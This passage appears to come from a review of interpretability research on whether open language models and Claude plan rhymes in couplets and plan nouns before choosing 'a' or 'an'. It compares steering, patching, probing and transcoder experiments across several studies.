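Maar and colleagues also traced how the rhyme reaches the second line in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They steered at the line break, in layer 27, and looked for places in the second line where the model's preferred continuation changed. In one of their four couplets, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and the second starts "And stood for years, enduring". The preferred ending was "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with steering toward "-ain".

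Let *d* be the score of "sun" minus the score of "every". It was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. The researchers then ran the model without steering but replaced the output of two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with their output from the steered run. That alone raised *d* to 4.61, so the two heads recovered

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}=\frac{4.61+2.6}{5.48+2.6}\approx 89\%$$

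of the steering effect. In the other three couplets they recovered 59, 93 and 66 percent. The 66 percent was not enough to change the model's preference, since *d* rose from −4.94 only to −1.07.

This is fairly direct evidence of backward planning. The heads carry information about the rhyme, which determines whether the model writes "every" or "sun", and neither is the rhyming word. But in the four steered continuations, the rhyming word comes only one to three words after the lines diverge.

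The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain positions, usually toward the end of the line. So the rhyme seems to be available throughout the second line, but the model uses it mostly near the end. Four selected couplets from one model can't show that this holds generally, and the researchers leave open whether other models also rely on so few heads.

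### How Qwen-3 fetches the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen reached a similar conclusion by another method. They had Qwen-3 32B write first lines on 43 topics and kept 985 of them. Five smaller Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then each wrote a second line by greedy decoding. The researchers looked up the sounds of the last words in a pronouncing dictionary. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", for example, it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 8B model wrote "A love that time cannot undo".

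They then took up to 100 successful couplets per model and drew attribution graphs backward from the rhyming word. In the larger models, the graphs showed the same process again and again. Their main example is "Fury burns where calm once stayed", which the 14B model followed with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid":

1. The model starts the second line with little planning.
2. Partway through, features become active that usually appear a few tokens before a line of poetry ends.
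3. These "near end of line" features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the place.
4. The heads bring over features for the sound of "stayed", which stay active until the model writes "laid".

Claude's attribution graph did not show what signals that a line is about to end. In Qwen-3, the "near end of line" features seem to provide this signal. When the researchers raised these features to five times their usual activity near the start of the second line, models above 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens early. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

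Setting the same features to −5 times their usual activity brought rhyming accuracy below 20 percent in those models, on couplets that all of them had rhymed correctly before. The lines remained fluent, so the intervention had not simply broken the models. Suppressing the "end of line" features at the end of the first line hurt rhyming to a similar degree. A narrower intervention redirected attention to the start of the text in only the five attention heads that had looked back less when the "near end of line" features were suppressed. This also hurt rhyming, though less.

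A model could produce good couplets without backward planning. It could generate most of the line without using the rhyme, detect that the line is about to end, and only then retrieve the rhyme sound and select a word that fits both the sound and the sentence.

### Swapping one rhyme for another

Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme to see whether it also shapes the line. They first needed a rule for finding rhyme features automatically. Qwen-3 often represents a rhyme with separate features, such as one for the vowel in "stayed" and another for the final "d". The rule therefore selected features that respond most strongly to short, varied word fragments that share an initial vowel or final consonant. It picked few wrong features but missed a fair number of right ones.

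At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the activity of the original rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features of a random couplet with a different rhyme, at seven times their usual activity. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line in the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, or up to 60 percent if matching vowels alone counted as a rhyme. This is a moderate success, since even the 14B model normally rhymed only 60 percent of the time.

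The researchers count this as forward planning because features at the end of the first line cause the later rhyme, but it is a weak form of planning. A feature for the sound of "stayed" may only record how the first line ended, which any method of rhyming requires. Changing that record would also change the rhyme in a model that looks up the sound only when it reaches the rhyming word.

The same doubt applies to the results of Maar and colleagues, whose steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers. Steering there may only make the model treat "wing" as if it sounded like "light". In both studies, then, a changed ending doesn't show when the model chose a rhyme, and the evidence for planning depends on how steering affects the words in between.

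Those words did change. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the steered and original lines shared before they diverged. In the 8B and 14B models, steering made the lines diverge sooner than random sampling did. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, it had no more effect than sampling.

The next experiment tested whether the changed words suited the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the steered line. It produced the rhyme about equally often from either line.

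They also ran the models without steering and measured how often the old rhyme appeared. The models produced it nearly every time from the original line and in close to 60 percent of cases from the steered line. This gap is weak evidence that the original words had prepared for the original rhyme, because the researchers had used only couplets in which the model had already rhymed successfully, so a score near 100 percent was largely guaranteed. The 60 percent score is more informative because it shows that the models could often return to the old rhyme from words they had written while steered toward another. This suggests that they can find a rhyme late and from many different starting points.

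Some results for the larger models do suggest some planning. Starting from the steered line, the 8B and 14B models did slightly better with the new rhyme and slightly worse with the old one. A minority of the 14B model's graphs also contained features for a particular word some tokens before the model wrote it. In one couplet, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the model uses such features to plan a short phrase instead of a whole line.

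### A crunchy habit

Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B the prompt that Claude had completed with "a starving rabbit". Gemma's second line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The researchers looked for planning with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the same activity they receive. To count as planning, a feature had to point to a specific later word, and suppressing it early had to remove that word and change the words leading up to it. They checked the model's predictions throughout the line and found no feature that met both conditions.

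They then inspected the roughly 26,000 feature activations that best explained the choice of "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promoted "habit" had a causal effect only at the last token. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the sound and the theme of compulsion combined at the end of the line to produce "habit".

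The line itself fits that account, because "A tasty treat, a crunchy" sounds as if it should end in "snack" or "bite" rather than "habit". If the model was writing toward "habit", those words were a poor lead-in to it.

Still, this is one couplet. The autoencoders cover only the MLP outputs, and they were trained on the base model, so they may describe the instruction-tuned model less well. They could miss a plan that is present. The regeneration test averages over 1,000 couplets for each rhyme family, so it can detect a slight tendency that would be easy to miss in a single line.

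### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Models tested on couplets | What the researchers tried to change or find | How they judged the middle of the line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B, base and instruction-tuned | A rhyme family | Do the words lead to the rhyme without the first line? | The line leads up to its rhyme |
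| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B, instruction-tuned | Features for a rhyme sound | Do the steered words help a steered model reach the new rhyme? | Forward planning, little backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Features for an exact word | Does suppressing the word early change the words before it? | Improvisation |

The difference in tests matters most for the first two. Let *a* be the first line, *m* the original second line without its last word, *m*′ the steered version of *m*, *R*′ the new rhyme, and *s* the steering. Maar and colleagues measured

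$$P(R'\mid m')$$

and found it above chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared

$$P(R'\mid a,m',s)\qquad\text{with}\qquad P(R'\mid a,m,s)$$

and found them about equal. These results can both be true. "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads to "light" by itself, while "Soaring above where true joy will" does not. But a model that is looking for a word in "-ight" can finish the second version too, with "ignite". The steered words favour the new rhyme, yet the model can manage without them.

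The regeneration test measures whether the line's words make the rhyme more likely, and the other test measures whether they make it more likely still when the model is already being steered toward it. The regeneration test is the more direct measure of whether the line is written toward its ending. The other test may also miss a real effect, because features at seven times their usual activity could push the model to the new rhyme after almost any line. Running both tests on the same lines would be the easiest way to settle the matter.

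Model family can't fully explain the difference, because Maar and colleagues reported regeneration above chance in every model they tested, including Qwen3 8B and 14B, which Hanna and Ameisen also studied. Model family may still explain part of it, because Qwen models are weak at rhyming. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than Qwen3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters. Models that rhymed better also scored higher on the planning measures, so backward planning may be especially weak in the Qwen3 family.

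How models split words into tokens seems to matter little. Gemma models have a single token for about 70 percent of the rhyming words in the dataset, compared with 51 percent for Qwen and Llama. When Maar and colleagues kept only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model, their results barely changed.

The interventions also differ in how completely they replace a rhyme. A steering vector averaged over 85 lines can capture everything that usually distinguishes two rhyme families at that position. The feature swap in Qwen-3 missed some rhyme features, so part of the old rhyme may have stayed active while the model wrote. The steered lines would then be a compromise between the two rhymes and would probably not suit the new one well.

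Sparse features can steer rhymes well in other models. In one test with Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues steered with the difference between features for "-eep" and "-ight" and got the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. The test used a single first line and two common rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen drew their new rhymes at random from a varied set. The published results don't show how much of the gap between the studies comes from differences in the vectors, the rhymes or the models.

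Instruction tuning is easier to rule out as the cause of the disagreement. It generally raised the scores in the 23-model study, and both of the more negative studies used instruction-tuned models for their couplets, so they should have found more planning if tuning mattered.

The distinction between an exact word and a rhyme family may matter for Gemma 2 2B. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that point to a specific later word, so a model that had selected only a sound could fail their test. The circuit behind "habit" did include features for sounds.

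Maar and colleagues found exact words harder to control than rhymes. They tried to steer second lines toward either "night" or "light", which rhyme, so that the two targets differed only in the word and not in the rhyme. After a first line ending in "tight", steering changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for a specific word emerges in larger models. The experiment used one test line and steering vectors from only a handful of examples, but the result is consistent with a difference between the Gemma models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Anthropic's researchers could inject a particular word.

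Another possibility is that Gemma 2 2B does choose its rhymes late. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin studied the base version of the model with cross-layer transcoders. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early decision that later layers do not correct. As in Jacopin's other tests of small models, injecting a different rhyming word worked at the last token before the rhyme but not at the line break. This agrees with the finding that the "habit" features mattered only at the end, although Jacopin used a different tool and different poems.

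Jacopin also tried steering vectors of the kind that had worked in the 23-model study. For each of 20 rhyme groups, the vectors moved the model to the target less than 0.5 percent of the time. The same procedure did work on a fact, changing "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39 percent, so the procedure itself was sound.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that planning appears in all models from 1 billion parameters upward. The prompts may partly explain the conflict. The base Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line but rhymed 78 percent of the time after seeing an example couplet, so Jacopin used four-line poems. In the main experiment, the last line was also complete except for its final word, so a plan could not change any earlier words. Model size alone can't explain the conflict, because Gemma 3 1B is smaller and still beat chance in the regeneration test.

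The studies agree more on when the models prepare the rhyme than on whether to call this "planning". In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads mostly matter toward the end of the second line. Qwen-3 retrieves the rhyme near the end of the line, and in a few couplets it prepares a phrase such as "in the night". In Claude's couplet, the only earlier word that the researchers traced to "rabbit" was "like", three words before the end. The clearest examples from Gemma 2 9B show preparation about as far ahead, so Claude and the better open models may differ more in whether they have already chosen the exact word than in how far ahead they prepare.

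## Rhyming couplets in open models: where the coming rhyme is stored

To rhyme the second line of a couplet, a model needs information about the sound that ended the first. It could leave that information at the first rhyme word and attend to it when generating the second. Or it could move the information to the line break and start preparing the ending there, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do with "rabbit".

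The word "fright" and the newline after it are only a token or two apart, but rhyme information stored at each has different implications for planning. "Fright" sounds the same whether or not another line follows, so a record of its sound needn't be a preparation for anything. The model also can't attend to later tokens, so its activity at "fright" can't reflect that the line ends there. The newline is the first position where the model has the complete first line available. The newline has no sound of its own, so if the model uses rhyme information from it, the model must have moved or computed that information there.

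Ma and Rui looked for such a move in 14 models: six sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), four of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) and four of Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion).

### Probing the line break

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the study. The researchers cut the second lines short and let each model finish them. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe used the activity at one layer and one position to predict the rhyming word that the model went on to write. On average, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline.

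In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the last word of the first line and at the newline than at positions inside the second line. We would expect the opposite if the rhyme simply became easier to predict as it drew nearer.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers measured how much higher the accuracy was at the newline than at the first token of the second line, using the layer where this gap was largest. In Gemma 3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest models. Picking the best layer inflates the gap somewhat, especially in models with many layers, and the intervals don't correct for this. This inflation probably can't account for a rise as large as Gemma's.

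A probe that predicts "night" at the newline may not be detecting a plan. It could learn from 1,000 couplets that models often follow "fright" with "night", and then predict "night" from a copy of "fright" stored at the newline.

### Patching the rhyme word and the line break

Ma and Rui used activation patching on five pairs of prompts to test whether the models use the information the probes detected. The first lines in each pair differ only in their last word: "fright" or "fear", "grief" or "pain", "dark" or "night", "bliss" or "joy", "doom" or "dread". The two words mean nearly the same, so a change of theme can't easily explain a change of rhyme. While the model processed the "fright" prompt, for example, Ma and Rui replaced its activity at one layer and position with activity from the "fear" prompt. For each layer and position, they sampled 20 versions of the second line per pair, 100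 in total, and counted how many took the new rhyme. One patched line ended in "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30 of 62, at about the same depth where patching the newline began to work. The effect of patching the newline peaked at layer 33, where 63 percent of the lines took the new rhyme (95 percent interval, 48 to 78 percent). The rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across the five pairs, so the estimate is rough, but the shift from the last word to the newline appeared in all of them.

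One would expect this pattern if the model copies the rhyme from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. If an experimenter changes the last word's activity before then, the model copies the changed rhyme. After that, changing the last word is too late because the newline already holds the old rhyme. If the experimenter changes the newline's activity before the copying, the model then adds the old rhyme on top of the change.

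None of the other 13 models behaved this way. The researchers also replaced the activity in all layers at once, with these results for a selection of the models:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
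| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The 85 percent figure for the last word in Gemma 3 27B is consistent with copying, because the patch covers all layers, including the early ones from which the model copies.

In two controls, the researchers replaced the activity at the last word with zeros or with activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the models almost never produced the target rhyme. Steering with vectors averaged over 100 lines per rhyme gave similar results to patching. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline between layers 30 and 40 produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95 percent of lines, but in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B it had almost no effect.

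The Qwen3 results fit well with those of Hanna and Ameisen, who used a different method and found that these models attend to the end of the first line when they are near the end of the second.

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the newline. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, doesn't use it. Neither does Gemma 3 12B, although Maar and colleagues could steer the smaller Gemma 2 9B at the newline. Something in the models' design or training must matter too, but nobody has identified it.

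### Five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B

Only attention can move information from the last word to the newline, so Ma and Rui searched for the heads responsible. Patching single heads at the newline had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by the share of the newline's attention that went to the last word. In three heads, that share was 95 percent or more.

Patching the top three heads together still did almost nothing, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46 percent of lines. Perhaps patching only a few heads isn't enough because the others still carry the old rhyme.

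The head outputs in this test came from a complete run on the other prompt, so they could have carried differences from the comma or the newline as well. A stricter method, two-stage path patching, isolates the route from the last word through the heads to the newline:

1. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, replace only the activity at "fright" with activity from "fear", and save what the five heads then write at the newline.
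2. Run the model on the unaltered "fright" prompt and insert only those saved outputs at the newline.

This produced the new rhyme in 57 percent of lines, compared with 63 percent when the newline's whole activity was replaced at the best layer, or about 90 percent of the effect. Randomly chosen heads and the MLPs at the newline had no effect. The 57 percent was the best result across different numbers of heads. The rate varied between 44 and 57 percent with five to nine heads and fell to 32 percent with 15. There is good evidence that a handful of heads carries the rhyme, but their exact share of the effect is uncertain.

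The heads may carry only the sound of "fear". The model could copy that sound to the newline and choose between "appear" and "near" only at the end of the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the researchers found features for particular words at the newline. Ma and Rui also counted only the final rhymes and did not test whether the words before them had adapted. Their result shows that the newline controls the rhyme, which is forward planning in a weak sense, but it isn't evidence of backward planning.

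Evidence from Gemma 2 9B also suggests that the model stores the rhyme's sound. Maar and colleagues identified a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was also active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second. If this activity only reflected the sound of the preceding word, the feature should have been active at both newlines. So the model seems to keep the sound available only while it still has a rhyme to write. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at the newline.

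Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't need the newline to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues stopped the model from attending to it, the model still rhymed, and its lines still largely led up to the rhyme. Performance collapsed only when they also blocked attention to the last word. The newline is probably the model's usual source for the rhyme, with the last word as a substitute.

### A spike just before the rhyme

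Jacopin used publicly available cross-layer transcoders to test two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one of the poems, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth lacks only its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and injected a feature for "around", one token position at a time. In Gemma, the probability of "around" stayed near 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> for interventions at every position except the last token of the prompt, where it rose to 0.457. In Llama, a similar intervention raised the probability of "that" to 0.777, again at the last token.

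The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Anthropic's result because both interventions worked at only one position. Jacopin corrected the claim in July 2026, because the intervention in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked at the newline, which had no causal effect on the rhyme in the small models. Jacopin now calls the last token a "commitment site" instead of a "planning site".

A change made just before the output word can't show planning by itself, because the injected feature can act on that word directly. In a follow-up study, Jacopin injected random features and found that each was usually also best at promoting its top word when injected at the last token. This happened in ten of ten draws in Gemma and nine of ten in Llama. The random features raised their words' probabilities to at most 0.003, far lower than the rhyme features did, so the rhyme features are unusually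 powerful, but the location of the spike is mostly a product of the method.

The follow-up also showed that these features were inactive at the last token before the intervention. "Suppressing" them therefore removed nothing the model was using and only pushed it away from "-out" words.

The spike also doesn't show that the models improvise, because a model might choose its rhyme early and a strong intervention at the last moment could still change it. The lack of an effect at the newline is more informative, but the original test was weak there because the poem's last line was already complete except for one word.

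Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline before the fourth line, injected the features there and let the models write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme at the end hardly changed, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The number of lines ending in an "-ound" word rose from 21 to 38, but many of these repeated the injected word. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number fell from 17 to zero.

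This shows that the injected features act on the next word, which isn't surprising, since Jacopin had selected them by the words they promote. Features of another kind might have carried a plan, as "green" seems to have done in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Another experiment avoids the problem because it uses no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the third line's last word, and replaced all the activity at the newline, in every layer, with activity from the other poem. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4 percent. The activity at the newline differed between the poems, so it contained information about the third line's last word, but the model did not detectably use that information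 to choose the rhyme.

The reported controls show that the patch doesn't disturb rhymes by accident. They don't include a patch at the rhyme word, which would have confirmed that the method can change a rhyme in this model. Still, the result agrees with what Ma and Rui found in the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, where patching the rhyme word had an effect but patching the newline had almost none.

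### Six methods that failed, and the idea of early commitment

Before using transcoders to steer by rhyme group, Jacopin tried six other ways of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including injecting the most active features, adding contrastive steering vectors and patching. None made the target word the model's top choice. The paper argued from this that rhyme planning, unlike factual recall, has no direction in the residual stream and is visible only through transcoders. The July correction limits that claim to the six methods tested.

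Other studies changed rhymes with very similar methods, and the position of the intervention probably explains much of the difference. Maar and colleagues added their vectors at the end of the first line, and Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word there. Both then let the model continue writing and accepted any word with the new rhyme. Jacopin mostly intervened at the last token before the missing word and required one particular word to come first. By then, a general rhyme signal may no longer affect the model's output, and the rest of the line still favours the original ending. Patching lowered the original word's score by almost ten points, a large effect, but the target word typically scored about 25 points below the original.

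Jacopin blames a success criterion that was too strict and methods that added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one. Neither is a reason to think the residual stream lacks the information.

The paper's broader hypothesis, prolepsis, is that attention heads carry an early decision forward and no later layer corrects it. Jacopin tested the claim about later layers by first injecting "around" and then, in the final three layers, injecting "back" at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, and that of "back" remained negligible. Jacopin used a single poem and did not test whether "back" would have worked in those three layers without "around". The experiment also created the commitment artificially at the last token, so it provides little evidence about a choice made a line earlier.

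Jacopin finds the same pattern in factual recall. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the activity at the subject's words changed 22.5 percent of the answers when done in the first four layers, but none of 596 when done in the last four. This may only mean that the information had already moved to a later position. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word stops changing the rhyme around layer 30 for that reason, but patching the newline can still change it.

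Jacopin also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, rhyming words appear among the model's favoured words in some middle layers and then disappear. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26, they remain until the output. When Jacopin skipped layers 22 to 25 in Gemma, none of ten couplets rhymed, but only two had rhymed with all layers in place, so this test provides very little evidence.

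The depth threshold is a hypothesis, as Jacopin now says, drawn from two models that also differ in size, training data and design. Ma and Rui's figures don't support it. Patching the rhyme word gave the new rhyme in 59 percent of lines in the 16-layer Llama 1B model but only 1 percent in the 28-layer Qwen3 0.6B. Depth may help, but it clearly isn't sufficient, and 16 layers seem to be enough to carry a rhyme to the end of a line at least some of the time.

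### A rhyme that probes can read but the model doesn't use

In Gemma 3, the probe signal at the newline was present in the 1B model, but the causal effect appeared only in the 27B model. A rise in probe accuracy with model size is therefore poor evidence that planning increases with size.

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word in later layers redirected the rhyme even where the newline already held a readable trace of the old one. This counts against the possibility that the newline still contributes in models where patching it had no effect, with the last word making up for any change there.

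The same caution applies to studies whose targets are less clear-cut than a rhyme. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes on models' activity at the prompt to predict properties of the response, such as its length and number of reasoning steps, and calls their success "emergent planning". Questions that need long answers usually look different from questions that need short ones, so a probe could predict length from the question alone. To show that the model planned the length, an experimenter would have to change the activity the probe reads and find that the response becomes longer or shorter.

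## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun is written

In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the noun requires "an" rather than "a", but a model with no information about the noun would usually do better to guess "a". It is harder to tell whether a line prepares for a rhyme at its end, because many different words can lead up to the rhyme.

This sentence is one of 458 that Hanna and Ameisen used, which describe 108 professions and 350 objects. The right article is "a" in 353 of them and "an" in 105. They put one finished example before each sentence, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because otherwise the models often didn't write an article. They also built two other tasks in which a small word has to agree with the one after it. In the first, the prompt describes 2 cats, 1 of which went away, and ends with "Now, there". The correct continuation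 is "is 1". In the second, the prompt describes a sea animal with eight tentacles in Spanish, and the correct continuation is "el pulpo" (the octopus), with "el" rather than "la".

The models did well on the more common word in each pair, and their success on the rarer one depended on size:

| Task | Common form | Rarer form |
|---|---|---|
| a/an | "a": right more than 80% of the time at every size | "an": never at 0.6B and 1.7B, improving at 4B and 8B, above 80% at 14B |
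| is/are | "are": nearly always right | "is": mostly wrong below 8B, always right from 8B |
| el/la | "el": usually right | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 60% |

The smaller models had trouble with "is" even though they could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number, and the smaller models still gave it after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". So these models can calculate the number but don't use it to choose the verb. They may not have it in time, since the test only shows that they can calculate it once the verb is in place.

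Given the wrong verb, the 14B and 32B models changed the number to match, tending to write "1" after "is" even when the answer was larger. Articles had a similar effect on nouns. After the right article, the larger models wrote the expected noun more than 80 percent of the time, but after the wrong one even the best did so only 30 to 40 percent of the time. So if a model does plan a noun, it can still change it to fit the article, for example by switching from "accountant" to something like "bookkeeper" after "a".

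### Removing and strengthening the noun

To see whether the noun influences the article, Hanna and Ameisen drew attribution graphs for each sentence. In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, features related to accounting are active at "is", before the model has written "an" or "accountant". These features activate others that promote "accountant" or its first letters, which in turn activate features that promote "an".

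The researchers then selected such noun features automatically. Each feature had to be active at the last token of the prompt and either promote the expected noun (or its beginning) or have the noun in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

In sentences that needed "an", zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often get "an" wrong. In sentences that needed "a", neither change had much effect.

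A simple model helps to explain the difference. Let *d* be the score of "an" minus the score of "a", and split it into two parts:

$$d=b+e$$

Here *b* is the model's general preference between "a" and "an", which is negative because "a" is far more common, and *e* is the contribution of the expected noun. For "accountant", *e* must be large enough to outweigh *b*, and without *e* the model defaults to "a". For "biologist", that default is already correct, so removing *e* does little harm.

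This also means that the zeroing result could be misleading, because any damage that makes the model less sensitive to its context might make it revert to "a". As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same token. Zeroing these occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them by five didn't improve it, so the strengthening result is better evidence that the noun features matter. However, the control matched only the number of features, and the random ones may have had less influence on the output.

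A stricter test would replace "accountant" with "biologist" and check whether "an" changes to "a". Hanna and Ameisen did something similar in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "four head of cattle". In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for one noun and strengthened those for another. The models switched to the other noun's measure word in about 20 to 52 percent of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. The sample is small, but the result shows that changing the features for a noun can change an earlier word to match the new noun.

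The Spanish task mostly failed. The models had few features for the expected nouns, and changing those features had little effect. The features that did appear often represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so can't by itself determine whether to use "el" or "la". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3's weaker Spanish is the cause.

### Does the noun feature push "an" directly?

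An "accountant" feature could raise the score of "an" without any intermediate step. The vector it adds to the residual stream might point partly in the direction of "an", perhaps because the two words often occur together. Combined with a general tendency to write an article after "is", this would be enough to produce the right form.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features again while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing them did less harm than before, and strengthening them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. So most of the effect on "an" passes through later features. The graphs suggest that these later features promote "a" or "an", but the test doesn't prove it, because it froze all of them at once. Freezing only the article features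 would show how much of the effect depends on them.

In the Chinese sentences, the direct effect was about half the size of the full effect. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, which may be why the noun features can promote them directly.

Hanna and Ameisen also steered the models with the noun features while they continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. The researchers take this as further evidence that the noun features don't promote the article directly. It also shows that the features can cause a later word, which is forward planning, but that they lead the model to write an article before it only when the context already calls for one. A story can just as well continue with "the accountant" or "her accountant". The published results don't separate out how often the article had the right form when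 the model did write "a" or "an", which would be more informative.

### Does the model store "an accountant" as one unit?

Perhaps the model treats "an accountant" as a single item that takes several tokens to write. It would then produce "an" as the first part of a familiar phrase, as it might produce the first half of a long word, and wouldn't have to choose an article to fit a noun.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible. The story experiment also counts against this explanation. If the features stood for the whole phrase, strengthening them should have produced the article along with the noun.

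More direct evidence comes from words that no model has seen before. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B. Kim and Lee first looked for information about sound in each model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They trained a linear classifier to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an", using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "banana" and "apple". They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. When they removed the single direction that the classifier used, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

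Next, they created 500 artificial tokens for each model, with embeddings resembling those of real words. They put each token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a [token]", asked for an English translation, and started the answer with "I saw". Then they varied only the token's position along the sound direction. The models preferred "a" at the value typical of consonants and "an" at the value typical of vowels, though the preference for "an" was weaker.

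The models can't have memorised an article for these tokens, so they must be able to choose one from a general property of the next word. But the translation prompt already contains the noun, while the accountant sentence requires the model to produce the noun as well as fit the article to it.

Kim and Lee studied that harder case with sentences from Wikipedia. They trained linear maps to predict what the model would expect after the article from its activity just before the article. In late layers, the maps' top five predictions included the word that followed the article about 90 percent of the time at best, far more often than for randomly chosen positions. They then used the maps to translate the sound direction back to the earlier position. Moving the activity along this direction to the average value for the other article made the models switch articles in roughly 84 to 90 percent of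 cases at the best layer.

These switches are weaker evidence than they appear. A map that predicts the word after the article can use the model's choice of article, because a word after "an" almost always begins with a vowel sound. The translated direction may therefore partly represent the choice of "an", in which case steering with it would change the article whether or not the model had already chosen a noun. In Llama 3.3 70B, the coming word became predictable in earlier layers than those where steering worked, which is consistent with the model choosing the noun before the article. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they haven't identified the exact computation.

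### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the choice between "a" and "an" in the same 23 models they used for couplets. They wrote questions for 20 common nouns and matched each noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". This gave ten pairs, or 20 counting both directions of steering. Each noun had 13 questions for computing the steering vector and five for testing it. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

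The researchers added the vector at a single token near the end of the question and let the model answer. They tried the last word, the question mark and the line break after it, and kept the best combination of position and layer for each model. The last word worked best in most cases. The question mark worked best for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, and for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B on the other questions.

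In all 23 models, steering toward a noun changed the articles in the expected direction. Steering from "eye" to "heart", for example, should make "an" less common and "a" more common in the answers. Steering also made the target noun more common, but the noun remained much rarer than in answers to questions written for it. Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so a change at one point can't fully replace it.

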